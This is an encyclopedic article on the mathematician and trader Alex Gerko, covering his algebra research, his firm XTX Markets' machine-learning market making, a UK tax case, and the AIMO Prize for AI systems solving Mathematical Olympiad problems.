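# Alex Gerko: mathematician, trader, founder of XTX Markets and funder of AI for mathematics

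## From mathematics in Moscow to running a trading firm in London

Alex Gerko, born in Moscow in 1979, is a mathematician who became a trader and founded XTX Markets, a London firm that uses price forecasts from machine-learning models to trade shares, currencies and other assets. He contributes to research on AI for mathematics mainly by funding it. In November 2023 XTX launched the AIMO Prize, which offers $10 million for AI models that can solve problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school students. He and the firm have also paid for proof-checking software and for mathematics teaching.

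XTX does algorithmic trading, in which computer programs decide each trade. Its programs mostly do market making, which means they continuously offer both to buy and to sell an asset, and the firm earns the spread, the difference between the two prices. A market maker that buys a million euros at $1.1000 each and sells them at $1.1001 earns $100, but it can lose money if the price falls before it sells. XTX first became known for spot foreign exchange, the trading of currencies for near-immediate delivery.

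### Education and papers

Gerko earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in mathematics at Moscow State University. He also has a master's from the Independent University of Moscow and one in economics from the city's New Economic School. His doctorate dates from 2004, according to *Alexander Gerko*, his entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctoral theses and their supervisors. By then he had worked for two years as a research assistant and assistant lecturer at the New Economic School, according to *Alexander Gerko*, his profile in NFX's directory of start-up investors. Bloomberg News reported in *Math whiz trades without humans to build a US$700-million fortune* (2019) that he studied economics after his doctorate, but the dates suggest that the two overlapped.

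He wrote his thesis, *Homological Dimensions and Semidualizing Complexes*, under Evgenii Golod, who had himself studied under the algebraist Igor Shafarevich (Mathematics Genealogy Project, *Evgenii Solomonovich Golod*). Its subject is commutative algebra, the study of commutative rings. These are systems, such as the whole numbers or the polynomials, in which one can add, subtract and multiply, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. A module over a ring is the counterpart of a vector space, a collection of things that one can add together and multiply by elements of the ring. Some modules have a basis, as vector spaces do, which makes them easy to handle, but most do not. To describe a module without a basis, an algebraist picks generators, lists the relations between them, then the relations between those relations, and so on. The number of rounds before the process stops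 is roughly the module's projective dimension.

The list of relations may never end. One example is over the ring of expressions a + bx, where a and b are ordinary numbers and x² = 0. The module consists of the numbers alone, and multiplying any of them by x gives zero. It has one generator, 1, and one relation, x·1 = 0. Because x² = 0, that relation satisfies another relation of the same form, which satisfies another, and so on forever. Over the ordinary polynomials in x, where x² is not zero, the list ends after one step.

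Algebraists care about this because they can learn about the ring from it. A local ring describes a geometric shape near a single point. A 1956 theorem by Auslander, Buchsbaum and Serre shows that the ring is regular, which loosely means that the shape is smooth at that point, exactly when all the ring's finitely generated modules have finite projective dimension. Later mathematicians looked for looser dimensions that would characterize less well-behaved rings in the same way. In *On homological dimensions*, Gerko (2001) constructed one that characterizes the Cohen–Macaulay rings, a much wider class that includes the rings at many points where the shape is not smooth. He also studied a larger version of a class of modules already used for complete intersections, the rings that arise when a shape needs no more equations than its dimension would suggest. In a Purdue University thesis, *Homological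 dimensions for modules and complexes*, Veliche credits him with both new dimensions.

The "semidualizing complexes" of the thesis title appear in the 2001 paper as "suitable complexes". These objects let an algebraist form the dual of a module, and for a well-chosen class of modules, taking the dual twice gives back the original module. This work has no obvious use in trading. Gerko was 20 when he submitted the paper, and 49 other papers have since cited it, a respectable number for such a specialized field.

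Gerko's paper on market timing, *A trading approach to testing for predictability* (Anatolyev and Gerko, 2005), proposed a statistical test of whether forecasts carry any information about average financial returns. The usual test at the time, which Pesaran and Timmermann had published in 1992, was based on how often forecasts of a rise or a fall were right. That can mislead a trader, because someone who gains 0.5% in each of six weeks and loses 1% in each of the other four has been right more often than wrong but has still lost money.

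Anatolyev and Gerko instead built their statistic from the return on a trading strategy that buys when the forecast is for a rise and sells when it is for a fall. If s is the position (+1 or −1) and y is the return that follows, the test takes the average of s times y, subtracts the product of their averages, and divides the result by its standard error. The subtraction removes what the strategy would have earned just by buying most of the time in a rising market. If the forecasts are worthless, the result should be near zero. Anatolyev and Gerko found that their test was better than the older one at detecting predictability, with a comparable rate of false alarms, and they illustrated it on weekly returns of the S&P 500 share index. Gerko presented the work at a workshop in Linz in the autumn of 2003, before he had a job in finance. Anatolyev later adapted this kind of test to data that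 arrive continuously, in *Nonparametric retrospection and monitoring of predictability of financial returns* (2009).

### Deutsche Bank and GSA Capital

Gerko joined Deutsche Bank in 2004 and moved to Britain in 2006. Accounts of his work at the bank differ. Bloomberg News says he traded equities and then currencies. NFX lists him as head of quantitative trading research until 2008 and as a quantitative currency trader for the following year. A short undated biography, *Alex Gerko*, describes his work in equities as "execution research", the study of how to carry out orders at the lowest cost. The more specific titles are probably more accurate, which would mean he began as a researcher in equities and became a trader when he moved to currencies.

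In June 2009 he moved to GSA Capital, a London hedge fund. Sources again differ on his title. NFX gives it as "head of FX trading", and Bloomberg News wrote that he "ran market-making". The best source is his own sworn evidence in a later tax case, which the First-tier Tribunal's *HFFX LLP & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* sets out at length. GSA hired him as a "senior strategist" to build high-frequency strategies for the currency markets with a team of researchers and developers, and the other titles describe what that job became.

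At GSA, his team received about 35% of the profits it generated, and he divided the money among its members. He accepted a lower share than he thought he could get elsewhere, partly because GSA would pay for a larger research team and let him keep ownership of all the code the team wrote. He understood that the share would rise to 50% once profits passed a threshold. The team passed it by February 2010, and GSA then denied having made the offer.

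By the middle of that year GSA had conceded the 50%, on condition of a new structure. In October 2010 it moved the team into a separate partnership, HFFX LLP, with Gerko as managing member. HFFX lent its members back to GSA, where they did the same work as before. GSA kept a veto over major decisions and required the partners to defer much of their pay. The Upper Tribunal's *HFFX LLP & Ors. v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2023) describes how each partner took the first £100,000 of a year's profit share in cash, while half of the rest went to GSA Member Ltd. That company invested the money in GSA's funds and, at its discretion, paid it back in thirds over three years.

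A partner who left on bad terms could lose everything still in the plan. This happened to one partner who left abruptly in 2012 for what Gerko believed was a competitor. HFFX then lengthened its notice period to 24 months.

### The separation from GSA and the leadership of XTX

By 2014 Gerko was doing no research, because negotiating a way out of GSA took up his time. He told the tribunal that GSA was turning towards more passive strategies and gradually withdrawing support for his team's costs, while he wanted to expand and needed his own infrastructure. By his account, GSA switched off the trading systems for a few hours during the talks to put pressure on the team. When he said that he might resign, sit out his two years and start a competitor, GSA answered that the whole team would forfeit its deferred pay.

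They settled on terms that let the business leave and let members of GSA take shares in the new company. Gerko said he would never have agreed to the shares without the pressure of the deferred money, and that the shares later proved worth far more than the sums he was protecting. All this is his side's account. It helped his case to show that GSA held the power, but admitting that he had made a poor bargain did not obviously help him.

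Gerko founded the new company, XTX Markets, in January 2015. City AM's *Deutsche Bank's fixed-income chief departs for market maker* (2015) dates the spin-off from GSA to July, so the company may have been formed in January and separated from GSA six months later. According to Bloomberg News, the name refers to a formula in the firm's trading algorithms. By that autumn, the firm was describing itself as the leading non-bank dealer in spot foreign exchange in *Deutsche Bank's Zar Amrolia joins XTX Markets* (XTX Markets, 2015).

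That announcement was about Zar Amrolia, the firm's first joint chief executive. Amrolia, who also has a doctorate in mathematics, had become Deutsche Bank's global head of foreign exchange in 2006 and held that job while Gerko worked there. He joined XTX in October 2015 and shared the role of chief executive with Gerko for more than seven years. Less than a year after he arrived, XTX overtook Deutsche Bank in *Euromoney* magazine's ranking of spot currency traders.

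His successor was Hans Buehler, a specialist in financial mathematics from JP Morgan. *Buehler Named Deputy CEO at XTX as Amrolia Set to Step Down* (Lambert, 2022) reported his appointment as deputy in April 2022. Buehler became co-chief executive on 31 March 2023, and Amrolia stayed on as non-executive chairman (Lambert, 2023, *Buehler Steps Up at XTX Markets*). Buehler left for an academic career in the summer of 2025. eFinancialCareers, citing *Financial News*, dated his resignation to late June, and Risk.net's *People* column (2025) reported that Gerko would be sole chief executive from then on.

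Joshua Leahy, the chief technology officer and one of the HFFX partners, also left the firm, having given up his directorship of XTX Markets Limited on 30 March 2026, according to Sikder (2026) in *After More Than a Decade at XTX Markets, CTO Joshua Leahy Steps Down*.

Gerko owns 75% of XTX, which has no outside investors and distributes its profits to a small number of partners, according to *跻身顶级富豪！* in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times, 2026). With a stake of that size, he can decide more or less alone how much of the money goes to mathematics.

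### The tax case

The deferred pay from GSA led to a dispute with HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, that ended only in 2026. The traders argued that GSA Member Ltd owed corporation tax on the profits it received, but that they owed no income tax when the money reached them, because it came as capital and because a payment that nobody is obliged to make has no legal "source". HMRC replied that the profits had been the traders' own from the start or, failing that, that the payments were taxable as miscellaneous income on receipt. HMRC lost the first argument and won the second at every level, including the Court of Appeal in *The Commissioners for HM Revenue and Customs v HFFX LLP* (2024). On 17 June 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed both sides' appeals in *Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs v HFFX LLP* (2026). It held that the deferred money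 was not part of the traders' profit share for the year HFFX earned it, because they had no contractual right to it that year, but that the process by which Gerko and GSA Member Ltd decided who would be paid was a sufficient source for income tax. About £22.5 million was at stake for the whole group. Bloomberg Tax's *Billionaire Gerko Loses Tax Fight Over Quant Trader Payouts* (2024) reported that Gerko complained of "massive double taxation". At the rates that came up in evidence, 28% for the company and 50% for the individual, £100 of profit would fall to £72 after corporation tax and £36 after income tax, whereas ordinary pay would have left £50. Gerko had testified that he never wanted the plan for its tax benefits and would have preferred no deferral at all, although one of his developers, Philip Howson, recalled Gerko citing those benefits as a lesser reason for it. Two months after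 the ruling, Hedgeweek's *XTX founder to shut down fund at heart of UK tax dispute* (2026) reported that HFFX was being wound up.

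## How XTX Markets trades with machine learning

### Why a market maker needs forecasts

A market maker has to quote prices before it knows who will trade on them. Suppose, as an illustration, that XTX is quoting the prices from the earlier example, $1.10000 per euro to buy a million euros and $1.10010 to sell them. Its model forecasts that the midpoint, 1.10005, will rise by 0.00008 in the next few seconds, to 1.10013. XTX would then expect to lose $30 by selling a million euros at 1.10010 and to gain $130 by buying them at 1.10000. Customers who also expect the rise will only want to buy, so XTX would mostly get the losing trade. It should therefore raise both quotes by 0.00008, to 1.10008 and 1.10018, which brings the expected profit on each side back to $50.

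A competitor without a forecast would not know which way to move its prices. To protect itself against a change of that size in either direction, it would have to quote 1.09997 and 1.10013 or wider, and customers would go to XTX for the better price. A good forecast therefore brings in business as well as preventing losses. XTX forecasts the prices of over 53,000 shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and crypto assets, and uses these forecasts both to trade on exchanges and to quote prices directly to clients.

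Some of XTX's other trades are bets that a price will return to its usual pattern, according to Kotova's *How a Moscow-born mathematician turned AI into a money-printing machine*, a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. For instance, if two classes of a company's shares nearly always cost the same and one drops 1% below the other, a trader can buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one and wait for the gap to close. The trader makes this trade only because of the forecast, whereas a market maker would be quoting prices anyway and uses the forecast to set them.

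Both differ from trading that relies mainly on speed. When the euro moves on one platform, a fast enough firm can buy at the old price on another before the quote there changes. This requires a quicker connection but hardly any forecasting, and some firms have built microwave networks to save a microsecond. XTX's executives said in Bloomberg's *Tiny Bank-Beating Trading Firm Doesn’t Use Any Human Traders* (2016) that they relied more on "smarts" than speed and could hold a position for ten minutes or more. Holding a position takes capital, because the price may move the wrong way, and XTX then had £100 million of capital for regulatory purposes. The executives also favoured "speed bumps", short delays that cancel the advantage of the fastest firms, though XTX stood to gain from any rule that slowed its faster rivals. Speed probably still matters somewhat to XTX, since Kotova says its forecasts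 range from milliseconds to hours.

### The firm's name

European Business Magazine's *Inside How Alex Gerko Turned XTX Markets into a Financial Powerhouse* traces the name XTX to XᵀX ("X transpose X"), a matrix from linear regression, though Bloomberg News did not identify the formula behind the name. The regression explanation fits a job advert from the firm, reprinted in Caproasia's *Ex-Deutsche Bank Trader & Billionaire Alex Gerko (Age 46) Trading Firm XTX* (2026), which credits the name to the "econometric methods" the firm used at first. Regression is the most basic of those methods.

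A small made-up example shows what the matrix does. Let x be the surplus of buy orders over sell orders in one minute, in hundreds, and let y be the price move in the next minute, in hundredths of a cent. In three past minutes, x was 0, 1 and 2, and y was 1, 2 and 4. No straight line passes through all three points, so least squares picks the line y = a + bx with the smallest sum of squared errors.

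X is a table with one row per minute. Each row holds a 1, which goes with the constant a, and that minute's x, so the rows are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). Xᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the two gives XᵀX, with rows (3, 3) and (3, 5). These numbers are the count of minutes, the sum of the x values (twice) and the sum of their squares. Multiplying Xᵀ by the y values gives 7 and 10. The best a and b then solve two equations:

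3a + 3b = 7

3a + 5b = 10

Subtracting the first from the second gives b = 1.5, and then a is about 0.83. If the surplus in the next minute is 3, the forecast is a rise of about 5.3 hundredths of a cent.

With a thousand predictors, XᵀX has about a million entries. If two of the predictors nearly always move together, many combinations of coefficients fit the past about equally well, and which one fits best is a matter of chance. Regression also finds only straight-line relationships unless a researcher adds others by hand. According to the advert, XTX moved from these methods to trees, which sort cases by a chain of yes-or-no questions, then to neural networks and finally to deep learning.

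### Deep learning and weak signals

The firm's fullest public account of its methods is a presentation that Jeremy Smart, its global head of distribution, gave on 2 March 2026 to the Canadian Foreign Exchange Committee, a group of banks and investors that the Bank of Canada co-chairs. The slides, which the bank published as XTX Markets' *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Market Making*, compare deep learning with older machine learning, in which a person has to choose the "features" that the model uses. For an older model to recognize a car, someone has to specify the characteristics of a car, while a deep-learning model works them out from the data. The order surplus in the regression above is a hand-chosen feature. A deep-learning model could start from the raw record of orders and prices in many markets at once, and might find a pattern that no researcher had thought to look for.

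XTX believes that larger models and more data generally make its prices more accurate, although the gains eventually tail off. The main difficulty is the low signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that the predictable part of a price move is tiny compared with the random part.

Such a weak signal can still be worth a lot if a firm bets on it often enough. A forecaster who is right 51% of the time, and wins or loses one unit on every bet, has an expected gain of 51 − 49 = 2 units over 100 bets. The standard deviation is about 10, so the forecaster still loses money nearly 40% of the time. Over 10,000 bets the expected gain is 200 and the standard deviation only 100, because the gain grows with the number of bets and the standard deviation with its square root. The chance of a loss is then about 2%. This is why it helps to trade thousands of instruments all day. The calculation assumes that the bets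 are independent, but real ones often are not, since a firm that is wrong about the dollar will be wrong in a dozen currency pairs at once.

With the same numbers, a false pattern can easily pass for a real one. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 worthless trading rules, each right half the time, on 10,000 past trades. By luck alone, about 23 will show a gain of 200 or more, as good as the real 51% forecaster's average. Testing those 23 on another 10,000 trades would remove nearly all of them, but the same test would also reject the real forecaster about half the time. A deep-learning model in effect tries far more than 1,000 rules, and according to the slides, it will "confidently" discover patterns with no predictive value. Collecting more historical data helps only up to a point, because real patterns change over time and old data may no longer describe the market.

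### Computing power

XTX now has 300 employees, up from 74 in 2016. It has over 25,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run) and more than a million terabytes of usable storage, up from 42,000 terabytes in 2019. An advert from September 2025 describes a quantitative research team of fewer than twenty experienced people, or well over 1,000 GPUs for each of them. In 2024 XTX opened a New York laboratory, XTY Labs, to bring newer machine-learning methods into its trading, and offered research interns there $35,000 a month.

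The firm trades about $250 billion a day across 35 countries. It gave Quartz the same figure for daily trading in 2020, when it had about 140 staff. Either the figure is very rough, or the large growth in profit since then has come from earning more on each trade.

XTX is building its own data centres to house more chips in Kajaani, in northern Finland, where the cold climate helps with cooling. It plans five buildings at a cost of more than €1 billion. The first has 15,000 square metres of floor space and 22.5 megawatts of capacity for computers, according to A-Team Insight's *XTX Markets Commits €1 Billion to Finnish Data Centre Complex*. XTX expected to start using it in 2026 and the second building in 2027. Most trading firms rent such capacity, but XTX hopes owning the site will keep training cheap while other AI companies compete for space. Agustin Lebron, a researcher at the trading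 firm EquiLibre Technologies, told the *Wall Street Journal* that XTX seems to have gone all in on deep learning.

The machines will probably cost far more than the buildings. The Irish Examiner's *Dell sued over $70m price increase for data centre servers* reports on a dispute over 1,680 servers for a 15,000-square-metre data centre, evidently the first in Kajaani. XTX's Finnish company says it agreed to pay Dell about $549 million, or about $327,000 per server, including $5 million extra for protection against price rises. Dell later asked for another $62 million to $70 million because components had become more expensive. XTX sued in Ireland's High Court, where Dell disputes its claims. Servers for a single building would use nearly half of the €1 billion, which suggests either that the figure excludes most of the computers or that the project will cost much more.

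### Revenue, profit and market rank

Press reports of XTX's profits usually cover only its British companies. The group's parent, XTX Holdings Limited, is registered in the Cayman Islands but pays tax in Britain. It has two main British branches, according to FX News Group's *XTX Markets sees Revenue rise 44% in banner 2025 topping £3.9 billion*. One trades with the firm's own money, mostly through XTX Markets Limited and XTX Markets Trading Limited. The other, XTX Markets Technologies Limited, develops the intellectual property and charges other group companies for it.

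Bloomberg News put XTX's profit for 2018 at £117 million, more than double the previous year's. In 2022 its British companies together made £1.1 billion. The later figures come from the Finance Magnates report *XTX Markets Posts 50% Profit Jump to £1.28 Billion on Trading Surge* and from Chmiel (2026), *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025*.

| Year | Revenue, British companies | Profit after tax, British companies | Profit after tax, XTX Markets Technologies alone |
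|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £2.5 billion | £1.1 billion | £1.08 billion |
| 2023 | about £2.0 billion | £835 million | £827 million |
| 2024 | £2.74 billion | £1.28 billion | about £1.25 billion |
| 2025 | £3.93 billion | £1.71 billion | £1.69 billion |

The technology company records nearly all the group's profit. XTX Markets Limited, the original trading company, made £791,000 in 2025. That figure is a poor measure of how well it trades, because the group's internal charges largely determine which company records the profit. The technology company paid the Cayman parent £1.78 billion in dividends in 2025 and another £592 million in the first three months of 2026.

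None of these totals covers the whole group. The Singapore office had not yet reported for 2025 when the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about the firm, but its revenue in earlier years was similar to that of the British companies. Adding the two would probably count some revenue twice, since a fee that a trading company pays to the technology company counts as revenue in both. Profit is the safer measure because the fee is a cost to one company and income to the other, so it cancels out. Even if the whole group took in $10 billion a year, it would keep only about $160 of every $1 million it trades.

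XTX's rank depends on the market. In *Euromoney*'s 2019 survey of all currency trading, it fell from third to fourth, behind firms including JPMorgan Chase and a recovering Deutsche Bank. XTX Markets (2026) reported that in 2025 it ranked first in European shares among non-bank electronic firms that deal directly with clients off exchange, as it had in four of the previous five years. It traded €177 billion this way, 50% more than in 2024. This averaged about €693 million a day, a small part of its total volume.

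### The risk of too few market makers

Smart warned the Canadian committee that the cost of deep learning could leave very few firms able to compete. He expected the currency market to keep splitting in two. Firms with deep-learning models would dominate the primary market, the central platforms where prices form. Banks and brokers would keep most of the dealing with their own clients, who also need credit and research from them. He said the market could become fragile if only a handful of firms can quote competitively on the central platforms.

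The fall of the pound in October 2016 shows how that could happen. Shortly after midnight in London the currency dropped by as much as 6.1%, and XTX's risk controls stopped its trading. An analyst saw the alerts and consulted senior colleagues, and they soon restarted the algorithms. Stopping was sensible for one firm, but if three firms supplied most of the prices and all had similar controls, they might stop together and leave almost nobody to trade with. Electronic firms do not always withdraw, though. Trading platform operators told Bloomberg at the time that these firms had recently offered more prices than banks in disorderly markets.

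XTX also expects more trading to move from the central platforms into private arrangements, because trading on a public platform reveals information about what a firm is doing. According to the Canadian Foreign Exchange Committee (2026), Smart also warned that a model might learn profitable practices that break the FX Global Code, the currency market's voluntary rules of conduct. He said firms needed effective controls to prevent this.

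XTX stands to gain from this warning, because banks that believe they cannot afford to compete may buy prices from XTX instead. In the same slides, the company describes its computing resources as "unrivalled". The committee recorded XTX's argument without assessing it. At the same meeting, however, Janet Dawson of the Global Financial Markets Association told the committee that rising costs were straining banks' currency businesses, which makes it less likely that many banks will build large clusters of their own.

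There are reasons to doubt the prediction. FX Markets (2026), a trade magazine, asked in March whether AI could be "the great equaliser" in electronic currency trading, and reported that market makers see real benefits from using AI agents to write code and analyse data. Such tools should help smaller firms with their software, but they do not replace the chips needed to train a large forecasting model. A stronger reason for doubt is that XTX itself expects the gains from ever larger models to tail off. If they do, a competitor with a fraction of XTX's computing power could come close to its accuracy. XTX also said that competition among the top three firms in its European share business increased significantly in 2025. On balance, concentration seems a real possibility on the central currency platforms and much less likely elsewhere.

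### XTX Ventures and Anthropic

XTX also invests in companies that use machine learning. Its venture arm, XTX Ventures, started soon after the firm but did not discuss its investments publicly until 2020, when it told Quartz that it used only XTX's own capital and that Gerko and Amrolia sat on its investment committee. XTX Ventures now mainly backs AI companies between their first outside funding and their second major round, and also gives them technical advice.

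Tech.eu's *Investor profile* (2026) lists 23 European companies that XTX has backed since 2021, in funding rounds totalling €625 million. That sum includes other investors' money, and €409 million of it went to one German company, Proxima Fusion, in July 2026.

Its best-known investment, in Claude developer Anthropic, does not fit this pattern. XTX's news page lists a *Financial News* article headlined "XTX Markets looks for AI gems after striking gold with Anthropic", which implies a large gain on the stake. XTX does not say there when it invested, how much it paid or what the stake is worth, and XTX Ventures does not mention Anthropic in its description of what it funds. Anthropic has now sold shares to the public in a record $100 billion offering, according to Hedgeweek's *Anthropic IPO lifts XN, D1 and Coatue as stock heads for Nasdaq*, so any shares XTX still holds have a market price.

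## The AIMO Prize

### The Olympiad, and why XTX chose a prize

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) began in 1959 and is open to school students under 20. Each country sends up to six contestants, who work alone. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems, and they must prove their answers. Graders mark each problem out of 7, so a perfect score is 42.

The score needed for gold at the IMO changes from year to year. In 2026 it was 29 points, one more than the total for four complete solutions. A contestant with three complete solutions and 26 points won silver, according to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026). Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reported that about one contestant in ten won gold in 2025.

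XTX adopted this standard for the AIMO Prize and split the $10 million into a $5 million grand prize and up to $5 million in smaller progress prizes (XTX Markets' *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*).

A funder who gives a grant picks a team in advance and loses the money if the work fails, while a funder who offers a prize pays nothing until somebody succeeds. Competitors for a prize have to fund their own attempts. A team that gives itself a 10% chance at $5 million should spend no more than $500,000 if the money is its only reason to enter, which is far too little to train a large AI model from scratch. A prize of this size will therefore mostly attract teams with other backers or other motives. Numina, the first winner of a progress prize, had support from the AI companies Hugging Face and Mistral AI and the investment firm General Catalyst, among others, according to PR Newswire's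 *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024).

### The conditions of the grand prize

The $5 million goes to the first publicly shared AI model that enters a competition approved by the AIMO Prize and performs "at a standard equivalent to a gold medal in the IMO". The design principles in the AIMO Prize's *About the Prize* also require the model to read the problems in the same form as human contestants do and write solutions that experts can grade by Olympiad rules.

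The same principles are slightly looser on sharing than the launch announcement. Winners only have to follow the prize's sharing protocol by the time they receive the award, so a company could enter with a closed model and publish it after winning. For the first progress prize, sharing meant publishing the code, methodology, data and model parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training (AIMO Prize's *The Progress Prize*).

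An advisory committee helps design the contests. Its first members were the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, the former US team coach Po-Shen Loh, the AI researcher Dan Roberts, and Geoff Smith, a former president of the IMO (AIMO Prize). Later members include Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on computer-checked proofs, and Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof-checking language Lean.

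Several AI systems have reached gold standard without qualifying for the AIMO Prize money. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both companies kept their models closed. The prize also runs independently of the IMO, so taking part in the IMO does not count as entering an AIMO competition.

A year later two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants matched, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and submitted their solutions to the IMO's organizers for grading. RedNote promised to open-source its model "in the near future" but gave no date, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model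 is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Even if RedNote releases the model, it will still need to enter an approved competition to qualify for the prize.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did just as well in unofficial tests. The investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to four AI systems, including the open-weight Kimi K3 from China's Moonshot AI, and said all four scored 42. Kimi K3 also got full marks in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), using openly available software that has the model review and revise its attempts.

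Nvidia's Nemotron came closest to qualifying. It officially entered the 2026 IMO and scored 30, one point above the gold mark. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how three versions of the model together wrote 384 first attempts at each problem. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 automated judgments rated it complete and correct, and otherwise revised the best attempts for up to eight rounds. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Nvidia released the two specially trained versions (the third was already public), the training data, the code and the submitted proofs. That probably satisfies the sharing rule, leaving the approved competition as the unmet condition.

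### The three progress prizes

The AIMO contests held up to early 2026 required whole-number answers rather than proofs, and allowed far less computing power. They ran on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Each team submitted a program that had to answer 50 problems the team had never seen. Teams could see their scores on one set of problems while the contest was open, but a second, private set decided the final ranking.

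| Contest | Level of the problems | First prize | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, April to June 2024 | Intermediate school competitions | $131,072 | 29/50 |
| Second, opened October 2024 | National olympiads | $262,144 | 34/50 |
| Third, opened late 2025 | IMO | about $270,000 | 46/50 on the leaderboard |

The first contest had a pool of $1.048 million, of which the top five teams could win $253,952. The rest was for the first team to score at least 47 on both sets of problems, and would otherwise roll over to the next year. Numina, a French non-profit, beat 1,160 other teams. It had gathered more than 800,000 competition problems with solutions, which it published along with its model and training scripts. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports that Numina's program attempted each problem 48 times and chose an answer by vote.

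For the second contest, the organizers wrote 100 new problems they called "AI hard", meaning that brute-force calculation or guesswork should not solve them (Rute (2024), in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*). NemoSkills won. XTX Markets describes it as an independent team including Nvidia researchers, while NVIDIA's *Math Test?* presents the win as the company's own. The team directed the prize money to Nvidia's charitable foundation. Nitarach attributes the result to training on 540,000 problems and to GenSelect, a method in which a model compares several candidate solutions and picks one.

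In the third contest, each program had five hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The reward for reaching 47 had grown to $1,589,248, about twice the sum left over from the first contest, according to Deleted User 968128's forum post *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025). More than 4,000 teams took part. Nitarach reported a top score of 46 in April 2026, but that score comes from the leaderboard, so the winner's final score on the private problems may be different.

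The amount paid out is also unclear. An event notice from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), says the prize "awarded over $2.5M" that year. Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* puts the prizes at $2.2 million. If nobody reached 47, more than half of either sum went unclaimed, and "awarded" probably means "offered". The larger figure may include side prizes such as the MathCorpus and ProofPilot Prizes, both won by Yi-Chia Chen of Waseda University.

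Kaggle's limit of five hours for 50 problems allows six minutes on one chip per problem. Nvidia's IMO run used about 4,800 chip-hours on a newer chip, or 800 per problem, which is 8,000 times as much. Nemotron had found all the proofs it submitted after 1,464 chip-hours, but even that is more than 2,000 times the Kaggle allowance per problem. An open system can therefore be good enough for IMO gold and still need far more computing than a contest like this one allows.

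A test in March 2025 had already shown a wide gap between closed models and the Kaggle entries. OpenAI and the organizers ran commercial models, including o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3, on problems from the second contest. With enough computing power, the commercial models solved all 50, according to Nitarach, while the best Kaggle entry solved 34. Part of the gap came from better models and part from a bigger budget, but the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed. By September 2025, the organizers were saying the gap was shrinking.

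### What decided the scores in the third contest

Nitarach entered the third contest and tested what affected the score. The usual method is to let a model attempt each problem several times and return the most common answer. If the attempts are independent and each is right 69% of the time, a majority of three is right 77% of the time. Voting helps less if the attempts tend to contain the same mistakes. The effective number of votes is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of attempts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

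Nitarach tried to reduce the correlation by giving the attempts different instructions, such as to start with small cases or to work backwards, but this did not help. The unmodified program, which used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, averaged 39.3 out of 50 over 21 runs. With an equal mix of four strategies, it scored 38. With an instruction to write code first, it scored 41, but then 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated the test. Replacing the model with the smaller gpt-oss-20b cut the average to 31. Raising the smaller model's attempts from 8 to 32 reduced the score to 26, because each attempt had less time.

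Nitarach's explanation is that the errors were already uncorrelated, since all 19 estimates of ρ were negative. However, for any problem on which some attempts are right and some wrong, the formula used for those estimates always gives exactly −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of attempts. This is −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three, so the estimates do not measure the correlation. The main finding does not depend on them. Scores varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so a single run cannot show whether an instruction raises or lowers the score by a point, but a gap of eight points between two models is much too large to be due to chance.

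Luck matters more at the top of the leaderboard. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one run in 25,000 of Nitarach's unmodified program would reach 46. Nitarach made 42 submissions. If 4,000 teams each made that many, there would be 168,000 in total. The leading team may well have had a better program, but a leaderboard score of 46 does not prove it.

In the organizers' tests, gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 of the 50 private problems at least once when given 20 attempts at each, and about 49 when given 100. These results suggest that a program using this free model might have won the $1.59 million if it could reliably recognize the right answer among the wrong ones.

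### The grand prize in December 2026

The grand prize still appears to be open. XTX has not announced a winner, and the prize's website describes the award as yet to come.

In June 2026 AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest much more like the IMO, with six problems and written proofs graded by experts. Entrants may start only from models in three families (OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus) whose makers publish the training data and code as well as the parameters. This excludes gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3 and Nemotron. The restriction makes a gold-level result much harder to reach, because the permitted families come from research groups and smaller companies with far less computing power than the leading laboratories. It is unclear whether such a result would also win the $5 million.

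Gold at the IMO is also no longer a measure of the best AI in mathematics. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported a test on ten research problems. The best system solved nine, while a system built on the open model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 to run and solved none. The prize was meant to close the gap between open and closed models, which has largely gone at Olympiad level but has reappeared in research.

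### Criticisms and replies

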